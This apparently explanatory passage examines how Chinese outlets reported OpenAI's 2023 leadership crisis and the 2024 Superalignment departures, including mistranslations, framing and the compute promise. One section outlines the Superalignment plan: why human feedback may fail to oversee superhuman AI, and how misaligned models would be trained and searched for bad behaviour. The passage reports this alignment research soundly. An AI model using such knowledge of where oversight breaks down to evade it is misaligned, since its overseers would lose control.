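# How Jiqizhixin reported OpenAI's leadership crisis and safety-team departures, 2023–2024

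## Jiqizhixin and the dispute at OpenAI

Jiqizhixin (机器之心, "mind of the machine") is a Beijing news outlet that specialises in artificial intelligence. It publishes in Chinese, mostly for people who work on AI or follow it closely, and uses the name Synced in English. In 2023 and 2024 it covered a long-running dispute at OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he returned within days. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the company's Superalignment team, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Safety was an issue in both episodes. People in and around the company disagreed about how fast to build and sell systems that might become dangerous, and how much to spend on keeping them under control. Chinese readers who followed the disagreement through Jiqizhixin depended on which English-language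 material its editors selected and how they worded it in Chinese.

### The outlet

Wizikey's media-directory profile, *Synced*, gives March 2014 as Jiqizhixin's start date, while AI Ecosystem's company-directory profile, *Jiqi Zhixin*, gives 2015. The 2014 date is more likely because the Wizikey profile is written in the first person plural and seems to be the outlet's own text. Neither profile names a founder.

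Jiqizhixin's early investors are better documented than its present owners. Marbridge Consulting's *AI and Tech News Platform 'Synced' Completes RMB 7-digit Funding* (2017), an English summary of a report on the Chinese portal Sohu, states that the AI company 4Paradigm "reportedly" bought a stake in the outlet's operating company, Jiqi Zhixin Technology, in August 2017. An editor's note adds that IT Juzi, a database of Chinese technology investments, also listed the deal, as a strategic investment of a seven-digit sum in yuan, or between about $150,000 and $1.5 million at the time. 4Paradigm was also to give technical support and help build a new content product. The summary does not give the size of the stake.

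Toutiao ("Today's Headlines"), ByteDance's news-recommendation app, led an earlier round in February 2017. ByteDance was already worth over $500 million in 2014, according to Marbridge Consulting's *Chinese News Reader App Lands USD 100 Mln Series C* (2014). Jiqizhixin therefore took money from two companies in the industry it covered. The other, 4Paradigm, listed its shares in Hong Kong on 28 September 2023, seven weeks before Altman's firing. These investments are a reason to treat Jiqizhixin's stories about Chinese AI companies with care, but a much weaker reason to distrust its coverage of OpenAI's boardroom dispute, in which neither investor had an obvious stake.

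The available audience figures don't show Jiqizhixin's readership in 2023. According to Wizikey's profile, by spring 2016 it had more than 140,000 subscribers on WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, where public accounts send articles directly to subscribers. Its WeChat account drew about 22,000 visits a day, and other platforms, including Baidu and Toutiao, added 30,000 page views. AI Ecosystem gives an undated total of 500,000 users across platforms. According to the Wizikey profile, technology executives, scholars, investors, students and enthusiasts have praised the publication. Many of its readers could therefore be expected to know what a neural network is, but fewer would be familiar with the politics of a San Francisco nonprofit such as OpenAI.

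Jiqizhixin's articles also appear outside its own website and WeChat account. Alibaba Cloud's developer site, for example, carries a copy of one of its 2017 articles, with Jiqizhixin's name in the headline. The *About Us* page of Synced, the English site, gives 2017 as the founding year and does not mention the Chinese publication, so an English article on Synced is poor evidence of what Jiqizhixin's Chinese readers saw.

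Jiqizhixin does its own reporting too. When a director at Huawei's research laboratory left for Toutiao in September 2017, *Director of Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab Resigns* (Liao, 2017) credited the news to Jiqizhixin. Toutiao had invested in the outlet about seven months earlier. Jiqizhixin has also published analysis by a team it describes as master's and doctoral graduates and working researchers. But OpenAI is far from Beijing, and the outlet has long used another method for foreign news.

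### Compiled reports

To make a compiled report (编译, *bianyi*, which joins "edit" and "translate"), an editor takes one or more foreign texts, perhaps a company statement, a newspaper story and some posts on X, translates the parts that seem to matter, condenses or drops the rest, and arranges the result as one Chinese article. Unless the editor takes care to distinguish them, the article may present the board's statement, a newspaper's anonymous sources and a stranger's guess in the same tone. With a straight translation, readers can tell whose account they are reading. *CEO被罢免,员工暴动,微软介入,OpenAI到底发生了什么?* ("CEO removed, staff in revolt, Microsoft steps in: what happened at OpenAI?"; Confino, 2023), Fortune China's main explainer on the crisis, carries the name of a single Fortune writer.

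Jiqizhixin has been open about how it does this work. In an article that released its in-house glossary, Jiqizhixin (2017) described a compiling team with more than two years' experience of foreign blogs, papers and expert opinion, and set out three rules for technical terms:

- For a common term, the team wants accuracy first and familiarity second. It prints the Chinese without the English and without explanation.
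- For an uncommon term, accuracy is the only standard, and the English usually stays beside the Chinese.
- For an ambiguous term, the editor decides from context. "Bias", for example, needs one Chinese word when it means a component of a neural network and another when it means a kind of error.

The team admitted it still made mistakes, especially with uncommon and ambiguous terms. One reader had complained that its Chinese translation of "differentiable boundary tree" was hard to understand without the English next to it.

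These rules cover vocabulary, but a translator can get every term right and still mistranslate a sentence. Jiqizhixin (2018) published an interview with Jack Clark, who then handled policy and communications at OpenAI, in alternating English and Chinese paragraphs, so the two versions can be compared. Clark predicted that language would be one of the last skills AI developers mastered before any breakthrough in artificial general intelligence. In the Chinese, language becomes the last field in which *humans* excel and, a few lines later, the last ability unique to them. Elsewhere Clark remarked, loosely, that people could now design AI agents that act in the world as well as ones that passively observe it. In the Chinese, people design agents that act and can then, to some extent, only watch them passively, which turns a remark about what agents can do into one about losing control of them.

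One interview from 2018 is not enough to estimate an error rate for 2023, and most of the translation is serviceable. But both errors are in the kind of sentence that matters in a dispute over AI safety, and readers can find them only by comparing the translation with the English. Compiled reports normally do not include the English. Many readers could not have checked the original anyway, either because they did not read English or because China's internet controls block X, where Leike gave his reasons for resigning.

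Other outlets' coverage of the board's statement on Altman shows the same thing on a smaller scale. The board wrote that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Board Fires CEO Sam Altman*). The Chinese version of Confino renders this as 一直不够坦率 ("all along not candid enough"), a harsher charge. On the technology site PConline, Asgardia (2023), in *突发!ChatGPT创始人Sam Altman被开除公司(附OpenAI人事调整声明原文)*, translated the quoted phrase well, but according to the summary above it, an "internal investigation" found Altman dishonest (不诚实). The board had written only of a "deliberative review process". PConline printed the English statement at the end, so readers who knew English could see the difference.

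### OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI was an unusual company. It started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its backers promised $1 billion but delivered little more than a tenth of that, according to a Chinese account on Coinlive, which reposts other people's articles and should be read with some caution. Computing power and good researchers cost far more, so the nonprofit created a business that could raise money from investors. It kept control of the business and capped investors' profits.

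Microsoft became by far the largest backer, investing more than $10 billion in total in 2019, 2021 and 2023. In return it got access to OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's cloud. According to the Coinlive account, which cites press reports for the terms, Microsoft would at one stage receive 75% of profits until it recovered $13 billion. Once profits reached $150 billion, Microsoft and the other outside investors would give their shares to the nonprofit for free.

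None of that money bought control of OpenAI. The board that fired Altman belonged to the nonprofit, a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which the board's statement describes as "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". Altman owned no shares. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Board Forces Out Sam Altman, for Cause* (2023) contrasts Altman, whom a simple board vote was enough to remove, with Mark Zuckerberg, whom Meta cannot fire. Investors and employees had a great deal to lose. Confino reports that they were preparing a share sale that valued the company at $86 billion.

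Because of this structure, the firing can be read as directors with a charitable mission using the one power they had, rather than as an ordinary coup against a successful boss. The structure does not show that they fired Altman over safety, but it helps explain why people found that plausible. Sutskever's roles also made that explanation plausible, because he sat on the board and was both OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the two people in charge of its most ambitious safety project.

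### Alignment and the Superalignment team

Alignment means making an AI system act as its developers or users intend. The Chinese term is 对齐 (*duiqi*), an everyday word for lining things up. A Chinese report on BTW Media uses 超级对齐团队 for the Superalignment team, followed by the English.

The meaning of 对齐 is hard to guess without a gloss, and Jiqizhixin's published glossary would not have helped. By February 2022 its *Artificial-Intelligence-Terminology-Database* had grown from 500 terms to 2,442, with university experts helping to settle disputed translations. Yet the glossary's *Letter A* section, which runs from "Absolute Loss Function" to "Autonomous Decision-Making", has no entry for "alignment". Editors may well have used 对齐 in articles anyway, but the gap suggests that the outlet did not yet consider the term part of the field's standard vocabulary. Under Jiqizhixin's own rules, a term's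 standing determines whether readers are also given the English.

OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023, with Sutskever and Leike, its head of alignment, as joint leaders. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes the problem the team was to work on. Companies at the time aligned their models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones, which they could not do reliably for a system much smarter than they are. The training signal would then fail where mistakes would do the most harm. OpenAI had no solution, though it thought such a system, a "superintelligence", might arrive within the decade and wrote that it could lead to human extinction.

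The team planned to hand most of the work to AI. It would build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align more capable systems. To trust that first researcher, the team would need to train it with help from other AI systems, which would assist people in judging work too hard for them to judge alone. The team would also need to search the researcher automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings, and test its own methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking that the methods caught them. Leike discussed the plan at length that month in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), so Chinese editors had a more detailed source than the announcement.

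The team gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems, and OpenAI promised it 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" over that period. The promise covered only compute secured by July 2023, so it might amount to a much smaller share of what the company would own later. Some reports soon left out this limit. A Reuters story in the South China Morning Post that month said OpenAI would dedicate 20 per cent of its compute power, and BTW Media wrote in Chinese of 20% of the company's computing capacity. Fortune (2024) reported, after OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25, that the company had not kept even the narrower promise.

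The South China Morning Post described the alignment problem as making AI's goals beneficial to humans, while OpenAI wrote of systems that "follow human intent". These are different aims, because a system that follows its user's intent could do harm if the user meant harm. The Superalignment team was also only part of OpenAI's safety work. The announcement describes separate work on ChatGPT and other current models, covering misuse, disinformation and bias. Reporting the end of the team as the end of safety at OpenAI is therefore an overstatement, though calling it a routine reorganisation ignores the team's purpose.

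### Four questions for each article

*What reason does the article give for the event?* The board publicly said it fired Altman for a lack of candour. Other people attributed the firing to a dispute over the risks of AI. An article can report this safety explanation as fact, as rumour or as one view among several, or leave it out, and the choice affects why readers think he was fired.

Whom Jiqizhixin quotes matters because OpenAI's directors, investors, employees and safety researchers wanted different things. In a compiled report, the editor largely chooses whose views appear, even when every quotation is accurate. It also matters whether readers can tell a named person speaking on the record from a newspaper's unnamed source.

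One question about Jiqizhixin's coverage is whether it explains the safety problem itself, namely why human feedback may fail with systems smarter than the people giving it. The explanation takes two or three sentences. Without it, readers learn that some people at OpenAI were worried but can't judge whether they had cause.

Each article's omissions should be judged against what was public when it was published. An article written the morning after Altman's firing could not include what came out a week later, but it could draw on the Superalignment announcement, which had been online for four months and included the team's four-year goal and the exact wording of the 20% promise. The board's statement was available in English from the first day, and by 23 November 虚境物语 (2023), a user of the video site Bilibili, had posted it sentence by sentence in both languages in *【中英双语】OpenAI宣布领导层过渡*.

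## The firing and return of Sam Altman, November 2023

At noon on Friday 17 November 2023 in San Francisco (4 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing), OpenAI's board told Sam Altman that it had decided to fire him. Chinese editors had a short English statement to work from, and over the next twelve days they had to follow three changes of chief executive and several competing explanations. A search for Jiqizhixin's articles from 18 to 30 November found none, nor any on the testimony that emerged later. The outlet may well have covered all of it, but how it explained the firing, whom it quoted and how it portrayed the directors remain unknown. Its readers could find coverage in other Chinese outlets, and its editors could draw on the English reports.

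### From the video call to the new board

Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel, waiting to see the Formula One race, when Ilya Sutskever told him on a video call that he was fired. Altman asked how he could help. The article *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (中国企业家杂志 [China Entrepreneur], 2026) takes this scene from Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, for which she interviewed about 260 people.

In its statement, which the blog page *Archive for November 17, 2023* (2023) quotes at length, the board accused Altman of a lack of candour but gave no example. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed Greg Brockman as chairman but meant to keep him as the company's president. Brockman resigned within hours. O'Brien (2023), in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, quotes him as saying, "Sam and I are shocked and saddened by what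 the board did".

Murati tried to bring Altman back during her two days as interim chief. On 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, who also served for two days, according to DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Microsoft meanwhile offered Altman and Brockman jobs. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*, wrote on 20 November that both men "now work for Microsoft", but neither took the job.

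That Monday, 490 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Slashdot's *Nearly 500 OpenAI Employees Threaten To Quit Unless Board Resigns* excerpts their letter from a Wired report. The employees wrote that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" and alleged that the directors had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and Fortune's *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (2023) reported his public regret the same day. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed.

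Altman and the board agreed on his return late on 21 November, which was already the afternoon of the 22nd in Beijing. Gordon (2023) reported in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* that Bret Taylor, formerly co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, were joining the board. Of the four directors who had fired Altman, Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora, stayed, while Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left. Metz (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO* that Altman formally resumed the role on 29 November.

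### Where the safety explanation came from

The board's silence led others to speculate about why Altman was fired. By 18 November, Fortune (2023) had described the cause as unclear but named tension between OpenAI's nonprofit origins and its commercial power as a leading theory. This tension overlapped with a wider split between "accelerationists", who want AI built quickly, and "doomers", who fear it. Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* (2023) also acknowledged not knowing the full story, but traced the conflict to Altman's drive to popularise and commercialise generative AI. Citing Bloomberg, it put Altman and Brockman on one side of the six-member board and Sutskever on the other.

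The Information, a technology news site, drew on people inside the company to report that employees had argued before the firing over whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. Members of LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a regular subject, quoted that report in *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* and looked through the directors' backgrounds for signs of a safety motive. They noted that Toner worked on AI safety, that Sutskever led the Superalignment team, and that D'Angelo had signed a public statement in May 2023 on the risk of human extinction from AI. D'Angelo's signature is weak evidence of such a motive, since Murati and Altman also signed the statement.

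Deccan Herald's *The fear and tension that led to Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI* gives Sutskever two motives. Three people familiar with his thinking said he was increasingly worried that the technology could be dangerous and that Altman was paying too little attention to that risk. Two of them added that he resented what he saw as a smaller role in the company. A report compiled from this article could include one motive and omit the other.

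Toner had also quarrelled with Altman. The New York Times reported on 21 November that some weeks before the firing he had reproached her for co-writing a research paper that he thought criticised OpenAI's safety work and praised that of its rival Anthropic. The paper was about safety, but Altman objected to a director criticising the company in public.

Two senior executives denied the safety explanation within three days of the firing. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the decision was not a response to OpenAI's safety practices and blamed a breakdown in communication. Axios published the memo, and *Archive for November 17, 2023* quotes it. Shear wrote on X when he took over that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Lightcap's denial is weak evidence on its own, because he belonged to a management team that wanted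 Altman back. The board had appointed Shear, and he had less reason to play safety down. From 20 November, an editor who presented the safety explanation as fact was ignoring published evidence against it.

### How other Chinese outlets explained it

Asgardia's PConline article appeared at 8:15 a.m. Beijing time on 18 November, about four hours after the video call. It gives only the board's reason for the firing, the only one then on the record. It identifies Toner by her post at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose Chinese name contains 安全 (*anquan*), a word that means both "safety" and "security". A reader could therefore mistake a centre for national-security research for one that studies AI safety. Lightcap's memo listed safety and security separately, a distinction that would have been hard to preserve in Chinese translation.

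葛佳明 (Ge Jiaming), a columnist for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, went further. Ge mentions two guesses then in circulation, a fight over how to divide the coming profits and a power struggle involving Microsoft and other shareholders. Ge considers the most likely explanation (最有可能的解釋) to be a disagreement over AI safety, the speed of development and commercialisation, with Sutskever on one side and Altman and Brockman on the other. This presents an unproven theory fairly and tells readers that safety was at issue. But Ge portrays Sutskever as the leader of a coup who wins over three other directors, and attributes the coup's success to the board's 奇葩 ("freakish") structure. A reader would not guess that the structure existed so that directors could overrule commercial interests.

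The version of the column that the news site BlockTempo reposted also contains a pronoun error that changes the meaning of the complaint against Altman. In the original English, his lack of candour hindered the board's ability to exercise its responsibilities. In the reposted version, it hinders his own ability (他履行職責的能力), which turns a complaint about obstructed oversight into one about a chief executive who was bad at his job. 葛 may not have made the error, because PANews, another site, edited the column before BlockTempo ran it.

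世昕 (2023), writing for the media outlet 刺猬公社, correctly translates the phrase about the board's ability but mistranslates "not consistently candid". In Chinese, the meaning here depends on word order. Asgardia's 没有始终保持坦诚 means "did not always remain candid", while 世昕's 始终不坦诚 means "was never candid".

世昕 tells the story as 72 hours of 宫斗 (*gongdou*), or intrigue at an imperial court. Sutskever's text message summoning Altman to the call is the prelude to an ambush, with 刀斧手, the hidden armed men of old Chinese novels, already in position. The call is a 审判 ("trial"), at which Sutskever announces a vote of four to two. 世昕 seems to have inferred those numbers from the two camps, because Brockman, as 世昕 also writes, did not know about the meeting and was not there. The directors had voted the day before the call, according to a later DeepLearning.AI article, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

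English-language journalists were hardly more restrained. Axios wrote of a "messy divorce". CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) called the firing a "surprise coup" and compared the affair to the television satire *Silicon Valley*. The Chinese metaphor does more to shape the reader's view, though, because people in a palace drama scheme for position and usually state principles to cover their ambition. It encourages readers not to take Sutskever's worries about dangerous AI at face value.

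Confino's explainer for Fortune China, dated 22 November, is a useful comparison because it deals directly with the safety dispute. It connects the firing to a wider argument about how to develop a possibly transformative technology safely and ethically, and reports critics' fear that Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast could have terrible consequences. It also notes that the board had still not explained what Altman had been less than candid about. But the article is inconsistent about the motive. The subheading states as fact that Sutskever and his allies had been at odds with Altman for a year over the pace of commercialisation, while the body introduces their falling-out with 有传闻称 ("rumour has it"). The article also dated quickly, since it has Altman leaving for Microsoft, with some signs of a possible return, and by that afternoon in Beijing he had his job back.

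After Altman's return, the Chinese service of the German broadcaster DW treated the affair as a contest of ideas. The headline of *两大AI流派角力* describes two schools of thought on AI struggling over how to handle its development, and the teaser suggests that such a dispute "seems" to lie behind the drama. This framing takes the safety researchers' concerns more seriously than an account of a boardroom power struggle would. It also attributes the firing to a philosophical dispute, which the directors had not given as a reason.

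### Q*

The most alarming version of the safety explanation came on 23 November, Beijing time, when Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the firing to warn of a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Reuters linked the letter to a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), which could reportedly solve some mathematical problems at the level of a schoolchild. Some researchers took success at sums as a sign of real reasoning, because a sum has one right answer, whereas a chatbot writing an essay can choose among many acceptable sentences. Reuters had not seen the letter. Fortune's *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI* (2023) repeated the story with "reportedly" in the headline.

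A person familiar with the matter soon told The Verge, an American technology site, that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the firing. One participant in the LessWrong thread *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI was precipitated by letter to …* doubted this denial, thinking that The Verge's claim relied on an OpenAI spokesperson.

OpenAI could have had a promising project called Q* even if fear of it did not cause Altman's firing. The claim that it did relied on a letter the Reuters reporters had not read. A Chinese report that gave only the Reuters version would have left readers believing that the board had acted to stop a dangerous AI system, but evidence that has come out since suggests other reasons.

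### What later evidence shows

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the firing for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had been within their rights, but that Altman's conduct had not made his removal necessary. This is strong evidence against the Q* story and against the idea that the firing was simply a quarrel over speed. Still, OpenAI did not release the full findings, and the board that received them had already sided with Altman by bringing him back.

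Toner and McCauley disputed the new board's view two months later. They accused Altman of putting profit ahead of responsible development and of hiding important progress from the directors, according to ChainCatcher's *The OpenAI board refutes negative allegations against Sam Altman*. Taylor and Summers rejected the accusations.

The strongest evidence that safety mattered comes from particular events. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Toner later found that it had approved one. Altman also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. If these accounts are accurate, the board could not rely on what Altman told it about safety reviews.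 A director could find that intolerable even without thinking GPT-4 dangerous, because part-time directors have few other ways to know whether anyone has done the checks.

Other complaints in the same account have little to do with safety. The directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it. Murati had doubts about his leadership, and she, Toner and Sutskever began to document his conduct.

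Sutskever's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which became public in 2025, supports the view that the case against Altman was about honesty. Sutskever had written a long memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of its material came from Murati, who then campaigned for Altman's return while she was interim chief executive. Outsiders did not know about her contribution to the memo in 2023, and it changes the story that 葛 and 世昕 told that year, in which Sutskever led and the others followed.

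Murati has since defended both parts of what she did. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (June 2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, quoted her as saying that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly. That April, she had testified in Musk's case about the same danger and her concerns about Altman's leadership. Toner, however, testified that Murati had been watching to see which way events would go without realising that she was the one who decided it.

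A similar complaint may go back to 2019. 中国企业家杂志, again following Hao, recounts that after OpenAI's first deal with Microsoft, some members of Dario Amodei's team thought Microsoft had received more access to the technology than Altman had led them to expect. This dispute was also over whether Altman had accurately described an arrangement that determined who could use powerful models. Amodei later left and co-founded Anthropic.

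The evidence suggests that safety was a factor in Altman's firing but not the direct reason for it. The directors removed him because they no longer believed him, and safety reviews were among the things they thought he had misreported. Fortune China (2024) gave a similar account in an October article on Murati's resignation, describing a "safety-first board" that came to doubt Altman's candour, partly because he had not kept the directors properly informed about the release of ChatGPT. Chinese readers could have had at least the outline of this account from the first morning, because the board's statement complained of obstructed oversight. The reposted version of 葛's column mistranslated that complaint.

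Other Chinese accounts still attribute the affair to a larger cause. A Chinese digest of The Verge's *Mira Murati的证词揭开Sam Altman被罢免内幕* (2026) asserts that it exposed fundamental disagreements over safety, commercial speed and the timetable for artificial general intelligence, but cites no testimony to support this. 中国企业家杂志 ran its article about the affair in November 2026, two days after Jensen Huang resigned as head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and invited business readers to consider how far a company depends on its leader and how well it has prepared for that person's departure.

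## The departures of Sutskever and Leike, May 2024

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike both announced on Tuesday 14 May 2024 that they were leaving OpenAI. By Friday the Superalignment team no longer existed, and Leike had explained his resignation in thirteen posts on X that criticised OpenAI's safety work. Any editor could translate this senior insider's account, whereas in November 2023 the directors had given almost no reasons for firing Altman.

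A search found no articles under Jiqizhixin's name from 15 May to the end of June, so it is unknown whether its readers learned of Leike's criticism, the shortage of computing power or the agreements that kept former staff quiet. QbitAI (量子位), a rival Chinese AI outlet, published a long article on 18 May. ChainCatcher's *Ilya leaves OpenAI insider exposure* (2024) is an English version under QbitAI's name, and Coinlive has a matching Chinese text. The article shows what a similar Chinese outlet could tell its readers within a day, but it is not evidence of what Jiqizhixin wrote.

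### Two resignations

Sutskever left politely, calling OpenAI's progress "nothing short of miraculous" and writing that he was confident it would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that was "both safe and beneficial" under Altman and his colleagues. In a message to staff, published in OpenAI (2024), Altman described Sutskever as a dear friend who was leaving for a personally meaningful project. In June Sutskever announced the project, a company called Safe Superintelligence whose only planned product was a safe superintelligence.

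The Chinese technology site ITHome reported Sutskever's departure at 7:47 a.m. Beijing time on 15 May. In *OpenAI 联合创始人兼首席科学家 Ilya Sutskever 宣布离职,将在未来分享新项目细节*, 泓澄 (2024) printed Sutskever's warm farewell post in English with a Chinese translation, but also reminded readers that he had pushed for Altman's removal.

Leike posted only "I resigned" that Tuesday, without thanks or a reason. The next morning, Fortune (2024) asked whether OpenAI's safety team was gradually being hollowed out, and pointed to the earlier exit of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the company had reportedly fired for leaking information. On the forum LessWrong, the first version of *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]* called the reasons unclear, "as usual when safety people leave OpenAI". For three days, an editor in Beijing could report that the two heads of the Superalignment team had left, but could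 only guess why.

### The end of the team

The LessWrong post named John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, as the team's probable new leader. But on Friday OpenAI told Wired that it had disbanded the team and that other research groups would absorb its work, according to Quartz.

The company also said the change had begun "weeks ago", as Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported. If so, OpenAI was already breaking up the team while Sutskever and Leike still worked there, so their resignations cannot have started it. The merger may even have been one reason they left, though Leike did not mention it in his explanation.

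A separate safety team has its own budget and a leader who can fight for it. After the merger, nobody at OpenAI had the job of claiming the computing power that the company had promised to Superalignment. There is still a reasonable case for spreading safety researchers across a company, because they work closer to the models it will release and other researchers find them harder to ignore. Axios thought OpenAI was coming to resemble "an impatient Silicon Valley startup". Salib (2024) criticized the company in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*.

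OpenAI had already confirmed that the Superalignment team no longer existed when QbitAI opened its article by reporting that Altman had sent a co-founder to take over the team and that outsiders still doubted its chances. QbitAI also wrongly claimed in its summary that the "scientific faction" had now left OpenAI completely. The new chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was a researcher who had led the development of GPT-4, and Schulman stayed until August, when he left for Anthropic to concentrate on alignment.

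### Leike's criticism in Chinese

Leike's thread appeared around midnight on Friday, Beijing time. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) was online by 12:03 p.m. in New York, or 12:03 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing.

Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. He wanted the company to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, alignment, AI's effect on society and "adversarial robustness", which means making a model resist deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. He worried that OpenAI was not on course to get these things right. Most headlines used his statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

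QbitAI reduced the thread to two complaints, too little computing power and too little attention to safety. It wrote that the safety governance of AGI (AGI的安全治理问题) had a lower priority than launching 闪亮的产品, a literal translation of "shiny products" that it put in quotation marks. Leike used "shiny" scornfully, to suggest products that attract attention because they are new. But 闪亮, which describes things like stars and bright eyes, is usually a compliment. 光鲜 ("glossy") would have been closer, because it can imply that something looks better than it is.

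The change from "safety culture and processes" to "safety governance of AGI" matters more. Leike was writing about how people at OpenAI already worked, meaning what they checked before a release and whether anyone would delay a product over what they found. He said the problem had gone on for years. In QbitAI's summary, the complaint is about a technology that does not exist yet, so a reader could easily mistake it for a disagreement about the distant future.

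Both QbitAI and another Chinese outlet turned a complaint about the leadership into one about Altman. Leike did not name him in the criticism. QbitAI's headline, however, has Altman cutting the team's computing power. In Science and Technology Innovation Board Daily, a financial newspaper, the summary of 19 May has Leike revealing that safety is not Altman's core priority. A chief executive is responsible for how a company divides its resources, so the inference is fair, but readers could not tell that the editors had drawn it themselves. (In ChainCatcher's English version the culprit is "Ultraman". The usual Chinese spelling of Altman's name, 奥特曼, is also the name of the Japanese television hero.)

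The two outlets also returned to the language of palace intrigue (宫斗). Science and Technology Innovation Board Daily introduced the news as the second act of OpenAI's palace drama, and QbitAI described a conflict between two factions that had been building since the palace intrigue of the previous year. But the metaphor obscured the safety dispute less than it had in 2023. QbitAI wrote that the "technical faction" and the "market faction" disagreed about how much priority to give safety, and called this the core reason for Leike's departure. In November 2023 a writer could describe a power struggle without mentioning the safety dispute, but that was harder to do after Leike gave safety as his reason for leaving.

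QbitAI did much worse at explaining why anyone should worry. Near the start, the article recalls the popular theory that Sutskever had seen something frightening, perhaps an AI system that could destroy humanity, and quotes someone's joke about waking up every morning wondering what it was. Leike had given a more sober reason for worry in one sentence, that building machines smarter than people is "an inherently dangerous endeavor". The Superalignment announcement, then ten months old, explained why current training methods might fail with such machines. QbitAI could have summarised that explanation in the space it gave to the joke. Readers can tell from the article's opening that the safety researchers had lost an argument, but not what it was about.

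The article properly attributes one important claim to Vox, an American news site, so readers can check it. Vox had heard from people familiar with OpenAI that safety-minded employees had lost faith in Altman, and one of these sources described trust collapsing bit by bit. Elsewhere the article quotes unnamed users of X, one of whom exclaims that OpenAI really does not seem to care much about safety. This adds nothing to Leike's thread, though it may give the impression that there was a second source.

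### The missing computing power

Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and was sometimes "struggling for compute", a phrase that Salib also quotes. He did not mention the 20% of computing power that OpenAI had promised in July 2023.

QbitAI added the 20% figure to Leike's complaint and left out his word "sometimes". In its version, Leike reveals that the promised 20% was 缺斤少两 ("short weight"), an expression for shopkeepers who cheat customers on the scales, and that this forced the team to struggle against the current. A subheading calls the promise partly 画大饼 ("drawing a big flatbread"), an idiom for making empty promises.

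Three days later, on 21 May, Fortune reported that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips and that the team's total allowance had never come close to 20%. Fortune's sources, several people familiar with the team, were anonymous, but their account fits what Leike wrote under his own name. QbitAI was therefore probably right that OpenAI had not kept the promise, but it was wrong to attribute that claim to Leike.

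A breach of the promise was also hard to prove, because OpenAI had not said how much of the 20% the team would get in each of the four years. An equal split would be 5% of the July 2023 total per year, but OpenAI could have given the team less at first and more later without breaking the promise. A small allowance after ten months is therefore not proof of a breach by itself. The refusals are stronger evidence, because a company that planned to provide more later had little reason to turn down a team that was already asking for more. Once OpenAI had dissolved the team, it could no longer keep the promise as made, though it could argue that the same research was continuing elsewhere.

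A shortage of chips was a serious problem for this team because its whole plan depended on computing power. Readers who did not know the plan might mistake Leike's complaint for an ordinary budget dispute. QbitAI's readers did at least learn that OpenAI had made a specific promise, so they could ask whether the company had kept it.

### Agreements not to criticise

On the same Friday, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported on the contracts that OpenAI gave to departing employees, one of which she had seen. It barred former staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many people this was probably worth millions of dollars, according to a passage quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's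 blog.

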